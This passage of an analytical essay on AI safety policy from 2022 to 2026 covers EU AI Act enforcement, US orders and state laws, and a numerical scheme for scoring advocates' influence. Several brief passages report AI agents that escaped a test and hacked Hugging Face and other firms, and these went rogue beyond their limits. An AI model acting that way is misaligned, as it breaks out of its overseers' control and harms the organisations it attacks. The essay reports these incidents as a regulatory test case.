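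Frontier developers ended up with a stronger regulator. The AI Office now has sole charge of most AI systems built on their provider's own model, such as ChatGPT, and can inspect offices in the EU and impose daily penalties. The gain is limited because a general chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system, so few of the Act's other duties apply to it.

The model rules were easier to defend because they did not depend on 27 national governments or on unfinished standards. They were also already in force, and the main companies had signed the Code. The high-risk rules, like Colorado's original AI law, would have reached thousands of businesses that had not yet paid to comply.

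In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" because the EU mainly gave itself more time. She thinks the high-risk rules are too demanding and wanted deeper cuts. Most of the duties are still in the text, but people whom an AI system screens for a job or a loan must wait another 16 months for those protections. Colorado also began with a postponement.

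### Enforcement so far

Until August 2, 2026, the AI Office could only talk with companies about their duties. Since then it can demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and restrict a model's sale. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before these powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents some of the recipients, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their heavier duties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv for *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the questions covered how companies stop people or AI from stealing a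 model, how much access outside evaluators get, and how companies monitor a model after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a request gets another, and can then be fined.

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face became public less than two weeks before these powers began. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act, though California did not require a report. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI notified the EU after publishing the post.

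By late July, Commission officials were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. The AI Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post summarizing a Euronews story.

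It isn't clear whether the Act covers such incidents, as *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) both point out. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's models were in a test when they got out. But the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, and the Act's preamble calls for developers to manage systemic risks throughout that life. If the exemption applies, the EU's rules could miss the kind of accident that safety advocates fear most, as SB 53 did.

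By early December the Commission had announced no fines under the model rules and no restrictions on any model. The duties had applied for 490 days, longer than Biden's order lasted, but the Commission had been able to enforce them for only the last four months.

### The liability law that never passed

In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people sue over harm from AI. Victims often can't see inside a system well enough to prove what went wrong. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. It would also have let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output, unless the company disproved it.

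The Commission announced on February 11, 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposed directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October. Since the directive never became law, it doesn't belong in a count of short-lived policies, but its withdrawal was a loss for advocates who had expected it to pass. A separate directive on defective products, adopted by the EU in 2024, fills part of the gap. It covers software, including AI, put on the market after December 9, 2026, and doesn't require victims to prove fault. It compensates only individuals, for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help a company hacked by someone else's AI agents.

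### Who gets the credit

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, lobbied from 2021 for the Act to cover general-purpose systems and counts their inclusion as a success. The timing gives the claim some support. On December 6, 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out, the Council agreed to extend some of the high-risk duties to such systems, so the idea was in the text before chatbots had drawn most politicians' attention. In April 2023 a dozen members of Parliament, including Benifei, answered the institute's open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models, saying they shared some of its concerns and promising rules for powerful AI.

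Others were pushing the same way for different reasons. That month the AI Now Institute, which concentrates on corporate power and present-day harms, published a statement by more than 50 experts who wanted general-purpose AI in the law. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, found that industry had most of the meetings on AI with senior Commission officials in 2023. It wrote mainly about how technology companies tried to weaken the model rules. Advocates probably helped put general-purpose AI on the agenda early. Parliament's negotiators deserve more of the credit for keeping binding rules in the final text, because they had to refuse France, Germany and Italy.

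Advocates' influence is easiest to see in the Code of Practice. The Commission asked independent experts to lead the drafting, and Yoshua Bengio, the best-known scientist warning of catastrophe from AI, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. A researcher from the Centre for the Governance of AI was a vice-chair of another group. The AI Office expects to review the Code at least every two years, and different drafters could write a weaker safety chapter without a vote in Parliament.

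## Scoring influence by the peak, by what remains or by total effect

The EU could weaken its Code of Practice without repealing anything, and a future British government could halve its AI institute's staff without closing it. A list of surviving measures would not show either change. Comparing what advocates have achieved requires estimating how strong each measure was in each month, then choosing how to turn those estimates into one number.

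### From strength to score

Let sᵢ(t) be the strength of measure i in month t, where 0 means no effect. Strength stands for how much the measure lowers the risk of severe harm while it works. It depends on how many developers the measure covers, what it makes them do and whether anyone checks. Adding up the measures gives the total strength in that month:

S(t) = s₁(t) + s₂(t) + …

If T is the month of assessment, then:

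- peak score = the largest value of S(t) in any month up to T
- current score = S(T)
- total-effect score = S(1) + S(2) + … + S(T)

The unit of total effect is one point of strength lasting one month.

Some of this strength would have existed without the advocates. If S₀(t) is the strength a scorer would expect without them, the corrected total effect is the sum of the monthly differences, S(t) − S₀(t). The corrected current score is the difference in month T, and the corrected peak is the largest difference in any month.

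In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord applies the same arithmetic to humanity's future. He plots its value as a curve over time, so the total value is the area under the curve, and the value of changing the future is the area between the old curve and the new one. This assumes that value comes in amounts that can be added and that each amount belongs to a particular time. Policy meets the second assumption only roughly. Incident reports, for instance, may be of little use until regulators have enough of them to see a pattern, so the twelfth month of a reporting duty could be worth more than the first.

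MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, in a technical report for the Global Priorities Institute, split the value of a state of affairs into its significance (average value per unit of time) and its persistence (how long it lasts). Multiplying the two gives the total effect. *Visualizations of the significance persistence contingency framework*, a blog post about this approach, imagines Oslo choosing between snow sculptures and stone ones that are less pretty but last longer. An executive order is closer to a snow sculpture because it is less likely to last.

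### A worked illustration

This example uses made-up strengths and dates that roughly follow Biden's AI order and California's SB 53. An executive order has strength 4 for 15 months. The next president revokes it, but some of its guidance stays in use, so it keeps a strength of 0.5. A state law of strength 2 takes effect 11 months after the revocation. The table gives the scores 11 months after the law takes effect, which corresponds to December 2026.

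| | Order | Law | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Current level | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Total effect | 71 | 22 | 93 |

The order scores higher than the law by peak but lower by what remains. Their peaks can't be added to get a combined peak of 6, because the order was never at full strength while the law was in force. Total effects can be added, so they are more convenient for judging a whole movement.

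When the law starts, the order already has a total effect of 15 × 4 + 11 × 0.5 = 65.5 units. From then on the law adds 2 units a month and the order adds 0.5, so the gap closes by 1.5 units a month. The law catches up after 65.5 ÷ 1.5, or about 44 months, in the late summer of 2029.

If a is the order's full strength, r is what remains of it and L is the law's strength, the wait in months is

(15a + 11r) ÷ (L − r)

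| Order at full strength (a) | Order after repeal (r) | Law (L) | Months until the law catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 44 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 30 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 71 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 2 | 64 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 26 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 131 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | never |

Small disagreements move the date by years. What remains of the order is especially hard to judge. Some scorers would count Trump's June 2026 order as a partial return, while others would say that it came from a different president and had different causes.

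If the order's strength is scored at 4, its lead over the law on total effect in December 2026 is more robust than the estimated date when the law catches up. The law would need a strength of about 6.5 to have caught up by then. But a skeptic could reasonably give the order a 1, because it let officials read test results but not delay a release, and give the law a 3, because an attorney general can sue under it. With those scores, the law has the higher peak and overtook the order on total effect in September 2026.

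If we know only that the order was stronger than the law, we can still say which had the higher peak. To compare their total effects, we also need to know how many times stronger the order was, and nobody has a way to measure that for AI policy. Calculating total effect is useful mainly for showing which guesses matter.

### What a peak shows

Political interest in AI safety rises and falls, and Whittlestone advises advocates to prepare for the rises by drafting regulation that has no chance of passing yet. The peak score measures what advocates achieved at the best of those moments. A funder would want to know this, because a group that can't use a favorable moment is unlikely to do better at other times.

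But openings can close overnight, as when Trump abandoned the signing of an order in May 2026. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, point out that a few last-minute calls stopped the order even though it disclaimed any mandatory authority. Without those calls, the peak for 2026 might be a little higher, but the advocates' work would have been exactly the same.

Verdicts at a single moment can be just as unstable. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* describes its author's embarrassment over one such verdict. On a Monday in the summer of 2025, after two senators made a deal on blocking state AI laws, he wrote that the AI safety ecosystem kept "losing every single major policy fight". Less than a day later, one of the senators abandoned the deal and the proposal was dead.

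The peak score also leaves out how long a win lasts. An advocate who wanted to maximize the peak score would choose an executive order from a friendly president, even if the next president was certain to cancel it.

### What survival shows

In a 2011 article on evaluating advocacy for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argue that funders should judge their grants over the longest feasible period and ask whether a reform lasted. Airline deregulation and tradable permits for sulfur dioxide lasted despite strong early opposition, while the Tax Reform Act of 1986 seemed momentous at the time but was gradually undone. Teles and Schmitt would also judge advocates on whether they have a plausible plan for protecting what they win.

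When a measure outlasts a change of party, that is good evidence that it had support beyond the party that adopted it. The American testing institute is the clearest federal example. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* lists parts of the administration's 2025 plan that advocates liked, including a continued role for the institute, export controls on chips, and DNA screening rules for institutions that receive federal money. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* describes the institute as created under Biden and strengthened under Trump.

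Whether a policy lasts also matters for practical reasons. Third Way, a center-left think tank, complained of "whiplash" in response to Trump's June 2026 order. It argued that developers can't plan around standards that change with each administration, and that consumers won't trust that anyone is protecting them.

Survival under the same party is much weaker evidence. Democrats have controlled California's legislature since SB 53 passed, so the law's survival doesn't indicate whether Republicans support it. The current score can also change abruptly even when advocates do nothing different. In the illustration, the order scores 4 the day before its revocation and 0.5 the day after.

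### What total effect adds

Total effect is the only score that counts work finished before a repeal. If a company fixed a security flaw because of guidance written under Biden's order, revoking the order did not bring the flaw back. The score also penalizes delay. Illinois's audit requirement scores zero until 2028, even though it is already law.

Scoring by total effect still misses effects that pass from one measure to another. SB 1047 had a strength of zero in every month, but its veto led to the expert report that shaped SB 53. The article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review gives an older example. The campaign for an Equal Rights Amendment to the US Constitution failed, but it led to changes through the courts that achieved much of what the campaigners wanted.

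The effect can also be negative. Teles and Schmitt warn that a modest reform can convince politicians that they have dealt with a problem, and that an early victory can rouse the opposition and make later change harder.

### The case against a one-party order

Jason Green-Lowe thinks Biden's AI order did harm of this kind. He ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied Congress for strict AI safety legislation until its money ran out. He insisted that any bill the group endorsed have sponsors from both parties, but an executive order has no sponsors. He thought it careless to push for one without first finding some Republicans who would publicly support the policy.

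He objected to more than the risk of repeal. He thought the order reduced catastrophic risk only slightly, because a company could report that its model seemed dangerous and then release it anyway. In his view, advocates would therefore have needed further laws, and going around Congress made those laws harder to pass. Separately, another critic in the AI safety community guessed that the order had polarized the issue by mixing near-term harms with the risk of extinction, but was less confident about this than about other complaints.

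The scores can take this argument into account. Suppose that the order in the illustration lowered the chance of a federal law of strength 8 by 25 percentage points from the month the state law started. The expected loss is 2 units a month, while the order still adds 0.5 a month, so the order's 65.5 units would be gone after about 44 months. If the chance fell by 5 percentage points instead, the expected loss would be 0.4 units a month and the order's total would keep growing. The argument therefore depends on how lasting the Republican reaction was.

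Green-Lowe's critics replied that many advocates had believed Congress would not act soon, which made an order attractive to anyone who thought time was short. One reader said that the order drew attention to safety testing inside the companies and made it normal to talk about regulating the training of models as well as their release. The same reader argued that having to report bad results gives a company a strong reason to avoid them. Another thought that Republicans only weakly opposed whatever Biden had supported. Green-Lowe largely agreed, saying that the Republican staff he had met in 2025 were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risk and were waiting to hear the administration's position.

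The claim of lasting damage has weakened since then, because Trump has signed a testing order of his own and Republicans have joined Democrats in sponsoring frontier AI bills. Green-Lowe's group held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years, but Congress still hasn't passed a frontier AI statute, so the bipartisan route scores close to zero on every measure of policy in force. His advice is sound for anyone who wants a measure to last, but the order wasn't necessarily a mistake in 2023, when no federal statute was available.

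### Working out what would have happened anyway

Correcting for what would have happened without the advocates can change the scores a lot without changing their ranking. Suppose that without the advocates, Biden would have signed a weaker order of strength 1, and all the guidance that outlived the order would still have appeared. Suppose also that companies would have published safety frameworks without a state law, which lowers the law's strength from 2 to 1. The advocates' combined total in December 2026 then drops from 93 to 56, and the law catches up with the order after 45 months instead of 44.

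It matters more whether the advocates caused a measure or only brought it forward. *Visualizations* describes contingency as the share of a measure's lifetime that would have happened anyway. If a law lasts ten years and a similar one would have passed two years later, that share is 80 percent. In the illustration, advocates who sped up the state law by two years get credit for 24 × 2 = 48 units and no more. Their credit for the law never reaches their credit for the order, provided that the order would not have existed without them.

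Charities that fund policy campaigns often assume that a win speeds up a policy by about five years. Based on the close referendums he studied, Freitas-Groff thinks that is far too short for ordinary state policies. But he also estimates that persistence over a century is about a quarter smaller for proposals with more than 55 percent support, because popular ideas tend to pass eventually. SB 53 passed an early vote unanimously and the Illinois law passed easily, which suggests that advocates may have brought these AI laws forward by only a few years.

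A scorer also has to decide what to remove from the imagined world used for comparison. Freitas-Groff's 40-point effect accounts for supporters of a failed measure trying again. When he counts those later attempts as part of the campaign's effect, his estimate rises to about 60 points. Similarly, removing one lobbying group from California in 2025 changes little, because others would have carried on, but without everyone who had worried about AI catastrophe since 2015, there might have been no bill.

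### Why credit doesn't divide neatly

Advocates make claims of this kind. *Sneha Revanur on how a small team of activists helped pass America's landmark AI safety laws* (2026), an interview with the founder of the nonprofit Encode, links the group to two state laws. The public record partly supports the claim for California, where Encode was an official sponsor of SB 53. But "helped pass" is easy to defend because it leaves open how much the group's help mattered.

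Evaluators have long struggled to estimate a program's share of a result. *Contribution Analysis and Estimating the Size of Effects* (Ton and Mayne 2019) notes that most contribution analyses can show that a program contributed to a result but don't estimate its share, which the people who pay for them usually want. One answer, which the paper calls easy and not necessarily incorrect, is that the share is impossible to work out.

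Suppose a testing order of strength 2 needed both a frightening incident and a plan advocates had already written. The counterfactual method credits the incident and the advocates with 2 each, for a total of 4, even though the order is only worth 2. Now suppose two groups each had enough influence to get the order signed alone. Removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero. Neither result is a mistake, but these credits can't be added up like shares of a company.

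The cause of a measure's survival is hard to identify. The testing institute's position improved in 2026 with the alarm over Mythos, and OpenAI now wants a federal regime that strengthens the institute and builds on state laws already in force. Both influences belong in S₀(t), the strength a scorer would expect without advocates, and could account for most of the institute's present strength. The head of one European think tank concedes that Mythos may have done more for political awareness of AI's cyber risks than all advocacy groups combined. He adds that a crisis produces regulation only where officials already know what the event means and what to do about it. If he is right, advocates who had spent years explaining the problem deserve some of the credit for the response to Mythos.

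Luck makes the estimate even harder. The campaigns for health care reform and for a limit on carbon emissions both had years of research, large budgets and broad coalitions. Health care reform became law in 2010, but the emissions limit never reached a vote in the Senate. The article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review suggests that the difference may have been mainly "dumb luck", and advises funders to judge a whole portfolio of grants, or an organization's ability to adapt, instead of a single campaign.

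The public record is also lopsided. *The invisible side of AI governance*, by a member of the French think tank CeSIA, predicts that perhaps 90 percent of policy work inside governments is largely invisible, and puts the invisible share of CeSIA's own work at 70 percent. The post lists policy outcomes without claiming credit for them. A scorer who relies on published claims will therefore overrate groups that campaign in public. Outsiders have little way of telling whether the private work is important or useless.

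For these reasons it makes more sense to estimate a range for advocates as a whole than to divide the credit among organizations.

### Measures that nobody bothers to repeal

A measure can survive because it's too weak to annoy anyone. Hundreds of defunct orders stayed formally in force until Reagan revoked them all at once. The current score would be misleading if it counted measures without weighing their strength.

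Weighting measures by strength doesn't entirely stop total effect from overrating weak ones that last a long time. A measure of strength 0.1 that lasts fifty years scores 60 units, as many as the illustrative order scored in its fifteen months at full strength. Few people would call those equal achievements, particularly if the weaker one protects nobody from a severe accident. A scorer could exclude measures below a minimum strength but would have to defend the cutoff.

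Freitas-Groff looked for this effect among state policies and found little sign of it. Policies he judged important lasted about as long as minor ones.

### Unfinished laws and short deadlines

In the illustration, the state law's 22 units cover only its life so far, and the rest must be forecast. By December 2026 the order is 49 units ahead, but the law gains 18 more units a year than what is left of the order. If both face the same constant yearly risk of ending, the law's expected gain on the order after that date is 18 units divided by that risk. The law should therefore finish ahead if the risk stays below about 37 percent a year.

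At a risk of 4.5 percent, about usual for a young federal program, the law's expected gain over the order is 400 units. Almost all of the score would then be a prediction, which a federal preemption law could suddenly make worthless. Reporting the observed total and the forecast separately is safer than adding them.

The formulas also give every month equal weight. Many advocates expect the risk to be concentrated in a few years, when AI systems become able to cause a catastrophe and nobody yet knows how to control them. A scorer who shares that view should multiply a policy's strength in each month by how dangerous that month is. If every month from January 2026 counts double, the law's total catches up with the order's in 22 months instead of 44. Biden's order ended before the release of the first public models that analysts widely put above its computing threshold, so on this view its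 60 units at full strength count for much less.

A short-lived measure can do more good than a longer-lived one if it covers the critical period. If nearly all the danger fell within 15 months, a safeguard of strength 4 that covered only those months would do about twice as much good as a law of strength 2 that lasted for decades. Green-Lowe similarly argues that a law that technology makes obsolete by 2032 is still worth having if it prevents an engineered pandemic in 2028. But advocates can't know in advance which months will matter, so a measure that starts soon and lasts is the safer choice, even if it is somewhat weaker.

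## The years 2022 to 2026 under each score

This section scores twelve real measures in place of the invented order and law. Each measure's strength is coded from 0 to 4, which estimates how much it would lower the risk of severe harm if everyone it covers followed it. A measure scores 0 until it takes effect, and it loses strength when any of its provisions are removed.

These numbers are a judgement, and a skeptic would object that companies often don't comply with measures. The second coding therefore gives 0 to promises, 1 to measures that only let officials look at models or test results, 3 to measures that let someone penalize a developer, and 4 to measures that also let officials take a model off the market.

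| Measure | Adopted (took effect, if later) | Strength at start | Strength, December 2026 | Skeptic, at start | Skeptic, December 2026 | Faced a change of government? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledges | July 2023 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | September 2023 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | No government controls it |
| Biden's AI order | October 2023 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | Yes, and Trump revoked it |
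| British testing institute | November 2023 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| US testing institute | November 2023 (August 2024) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes, in Britain and the US |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | 2024 (August 2025) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | Partly: a new Commission in late 2024 |
| SB 53, California | September 2025 (January 2026) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | No |
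| RAISE Act, New York | December 2025 (January 2027) | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | No |
| Trump's testing order | June 2026 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| SB 315, Illinois | July 2026 (January 2027) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | No |
| White House accord | September 2026 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |

Biden's order and SB 53 keep the strengths they had in the illustration. The American institute keeps a strength of 1 because it now tests models from more companies but publishes less about them. The Seoul commitments lose half their strength in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to stop. The table omits SB 1047, Colorado's first AI law and the EU's liability directive because they never took effect and would be zero under every score.

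None of the five newest measures has faced a change of government. The December 2026 columns therefore flatter the last two years.

### Ranking the years

The next table groups measures by the year governments and companies adopted them. The peak is the highest combined strength a year's measures reached in any month. The total effect is the sum of their combined strength in each whole month through November 2026.

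| Year | Peak | Current | Total effect | Skeptic's peak | Skeptic's current | Skeptic's total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 9 | 5 | 243.5 | 3 | 2 | 78 |
| 2024 | 6 | 5 | 115 | 4 | 4 | 28 |
| 2025 | 2 | 2 | 22 | 3 | 3 | 33 |
| 2026 | 3 | 3 | 14 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

**2022** is the baseline. The EU was working on the AI Act and the liability directive, but nothing was yet in force.

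**2023** is the high point on the first coding. All five of its measures arrived between July and November, but their combined strength was highest from September 2024, when the American institute could start testing under its first agreements, to January 2025. About half of that strength remains, most of it from the two institutes.

The year **2024** ties with 2023 on the current score and ranks first on the skeptic's because the EU's model rules became law that year, though people remember it for Newsom's veto of SB 1047. Negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act in December 2023, and if the credit goes to that month instead, 2023 ranks first on every score under both codings.

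In **2025** Trump revoked Biden's order, and California and New York passed their laws. The revocation lowers the scores for 2023, when Biden signed the order, so the ranking makes 2025 look better than it felt to advocates at the time. Counting only measures by the American government, the states and Anthropic, plus the White House pledges, strength in force fell from 7 to 3.5 in January 2025 and didn't return to 7 until June 2026.

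**2026** is harder to interpret because Anthropic loosened its policy in the same year as Trump's testing order, the Illinois law and the White House accord. Trump said about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

The federal Super Intelligence Force first met in October. It commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and assigned a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, to set up incident reporting (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Neither the report nor the incident reporting exists yet, so neither earns a point.

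On the first coding, 2023 ranks first on peak and total effect but ties with 2024 on the current score. 2026 ranks above 2025 on peak and current score but below it on total effect, because the 2026 measures have had so little time to work. On the skeptic's coding, 2024 ranks first on peak and current score but third on total effect. 2023 ranks first on total effect but third on the current score, behind 2024 and 2025.

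2023 may not stay ahead even under the skeptic's score. If New York's law starts on time and nothing else changes, the 2025 laws will overtake the 2023 measures on total effect around the end of 2027.

The combined score of all measures in force, whatever year they came from, is 8 in December 2023, 11 a year later, 11.5 in December 2025 and 15 in December 2026. The skeptic's totals for the same dates are 2, 3, 3 and 10. Under both codings, the measures in force are at their strongest so far in December 2026, which doesn't fit the usual account of a peak in 2023 followed by decline.

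That result depends heavily on European measures. American measures alone score 8 in December 2026, against 7 before the revocation, and the coding is too rough for a one-point difference to mean much. A scorer who thinks Mythos would have led to the June order and the September accord even without advocates would subtract 3 points, leaving 5. So whether advocates are stronger in the United States than they were under Biden depends on who gets credit for Trump's order.

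### After FTX and the OpenAI dispute

A common claim is that advocates lost their influence after two scandals. The crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 because of accounting fraud. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a famous supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many people who fund or research AI safety belong to it. A year later, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Fortune (2023) reported that at least two of the directors had ties to the movement. David Sacks, who later became Trump's AI adviser, predicted that the two episodes would put "the nail in the coffin" of effective altruism.

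Effective altruists and AI safety advocates are different groups, though critics often treat them as one. A movement can lose its reputation while policies that some of its members wanted continue to pass.

The claim fails for FTX on all three scores, because every measure in the table came after the exchange collapsed. The scandal may still have done harm. ChatGPT came out in the same month, and the rush of political attention it brought would have hidden almost any damage. Advocates might have won more in 2023 if FTX had survived or failed quietly, but there is no way to check.

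The OpenAI dispute is a better test because the five measures from 2023 came before the board acted and the other seven came after.

- **Peak score:** the earlier measures reached 9 together, and the later ones have reached 10. For the skeptic it is 3 against 8.
- **Current score:** the earlier measures stand at 5 and the later ones at 10. For the skeptic it is 2 against 8.
- **Total effect:** the earlier measures lead by 243.5 to 151, or by 78 to 67 for the skeptic. They have had longer to work. At present rates the later ones would catch up in the middle of 2028 on the first coding and early in 2027 on the skeptic's.

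The pace of new wins partly supports the claim. The five earlier measures took five months and had a combined starting strength of 9. The seven since then have taken three years to reach 16, including two laws that haven't taken effect. Advocates have been winning more slowly since November 2023, although by then they had already won the easiest requests, including one-time steps such as founding a government's first testing institute.

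The change of president in January 2025 further complicates the comparison. The 2023 measures have lost 4 points of strength, 3.5 of them when Trump revoked Biden's order. The revocation came 14 months after the OpenAI dispute. In those 14 months, none of the five measures lost any strength, and their combined strength rose from 8 to 11. Someone who looks only at the current score might blame the dispute for the later loss.

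Advocates in Britain and the EU were tied to the same scandals as those in America but did not face a Trump administration. Neither the British institute nor the EU's model rules lost strength on either coding, which suggests that the American losses came from the election rather than the scandals. But these are only two cases, and European politicians may have cared less than American ones about a quarrel in San Francisco.

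The scandals could still have mattered by giving Trump's side a target. Forlini (2026) reports in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that in September 2026 the Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and Michael called the movement's ideology "dangerous". A month later Michael was in charge of designing incident reporting, which AI safety advocates have wanted for years. Forlini also cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and notes that anti-AI feeling seems to have grown since the attacks began. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), a hostile article in The New Republic, treats the movement's decline after FTX as brief.

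### What advocates and critics concluded at the time

In a May 2024 column, which The Irish Times ran as *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that people would remember that month as the one when "the AI safety movement died". He thought the movement had peaked in March 2023, when many prominent people signed a petition asking developers to pause for six months. His evidence was that the Senate's leaders were more interested in helping AI than in slowing it, that the companies were competing harder than ever, and that financial markets showed no sign of expecting disaster.

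Cowen's column appeared in the same week as the Seoul commitments. The blogger thezvi remarked in *AI #65* that the timing could hardly have been worse. Cowen was right that the pause petition got nowhere, and Congress still hasn't passed a frontier AI law. The rest of his verdict is out of date. Three of the states whose bills he called the biggest remaining obstacle to AI development now have frontier laws. He expected federal law to absorb the state bills, as had happened in other fields, but Congress has refused to override those laws. On the first coding, the strength of all measures in force has nearly doubled since he wrote.

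Anton Leicht, a German policy researcher, reviewed the results place by place in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (December 3, 2024). SB 1047 had failed and left behind an organized opposition, Biden's order was in danger, Britain was keeping its commitments, and he doubted the EU's rules would reach far. He thought advocates had asked for binding rules too early, when the dangers were still speculative, so companies faced the costs at once and voters saw no benefit. He considered the testing institutes the real success and thought advocates should have spent more of their effort protecting them.

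His warning about the order came true seven weeks later. His view of the institutes has also held up fairly well, since together they account for more than half of what remains from 2023. But he praised them partly for staying out of partisan fights, and the American institute has since lost a director after four days and been told to stop publishing. His doubts about the EU look weaker now that the Commission can fine developers. He also questioned whether the campaigns had made comprehensive American legislation by 2028 more likely, which remains unclear.

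Events in 2026 give mixed evidence on whether advocates should have waited, as Leicht suggested. A model that could hack moved the White House faster than years of warnings had, which supports him. But Trump's officials turned to a testing institute that already existed, and California had a frontier law to strengthen after the Hugging Face hack only because the fight over SB 1047 had led to SB 53.

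Leicht was gloomier in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, published on February 17, 2025, after the Paris summit. He wrote of "the fleeting victories of 2023" and advised advocates not to prepare for another fight like the one over SB 1047 in California. He feared that state laws would do little for safety and that opponents would blame advocates for every badly written clause. Seven months later Newsom signed SB 53, and New York and Illinois followed with their own laws. None of the three has produced the backlash he feared, perhaps because they ask for much less than SB 1047 did.

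The same essay argued that politicians had no reason to put AI safety first, because voters who approved of it in polls never ranked it among their priorities. The 2026 midterms have made much of this argument out of date. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Political committees that favor regulation or oppose the industry outspent pro-industry ones by $44.4 million to $27.9 million. In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia won a state Senate seat after the White House had pressed him to drop his AI transparency bill (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026).

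However, the exit poll put data centers and AI in one question, and a voter angry about electricity bills may not care about engineered pandemics. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* calls traditional safety concerns "a very junior partner" in the anti-AI coalition and quotes Leicht's point that environmental and labor groups have bigger lobbies. Campaign spending doesn't always bring influence, either. Alex Bores lost his congressional primary in June after two AI companies had spent $27 million on the race, according to Fortune (2026), and the winner, Micah Lasher, promised to take his cues from neither company.

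Around the end of the summer of 2025, a former employee of the Center for AI Policy wrote an account of why the group closed, which also focused on money. The former employee blamed the group's own mistakes, mainly hiring too fast, and funders who set a higher bar for lobbying than for research. The writer estimated that about $20 million a year, less than 3 percent of all spending on AI safety, went to direct advocacy. On the group's impact, the writer admitted that "we don't really know", and listed three sets of edits that congressional offices accepted in draft bills and about a dozen endorsements.

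The account's complaint about money already looks dated. Even if only half of the $44.4 million came from people worried about catastrophe, they spent more on one election than advocates had been spending on lobbying in a year. But campaign money and lobbying serve different purposes, and some of the new money comes from Anthropic. Another complaint in the account was that nobody was still drafting legislation strong enough to reduce the risk substantially. The center's model bill proposed a licensing system with independent auditors and emergency powers. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act now proposes something similar, but there is no evidence that the center's bill influenced it.

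Advocates were still pessimistic in April 2026. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts by a researcher who had helped design the companies' safety policies, looks back at the plan many advocates had in 2024. They hoped to gain time through conditional promises from the companies and use it to have AI systems help solve the safety problem. The researcher now thought a single company's promises were unlikely to hold, citing Anthropic's looser policy and the possibility that xAI had already broken its own. The Trump administration had opposed or revoked many of the developments in Washington that had looked hopeful. However, the government institutes and most of the companies' safety teams still existed, and many had grown.

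The answer to the title's question was no. The judgement on company promises has held up, and the September accord is another set of promises that nobody can enforce. The judgement on Washington was out of date within two months, when Trump signed his order. The third post in the series had already given the likely reason, arguing that people are more reasonable about concrete dangers than abstract ones, with Mythos as its example.

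Another retrospective, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, says that EU lawmakers have "delayed and slimmed down the AI Act's key provisions". That is true of the rules for high-risk systems but not of the rules for AI models, which matter more for severe risks.

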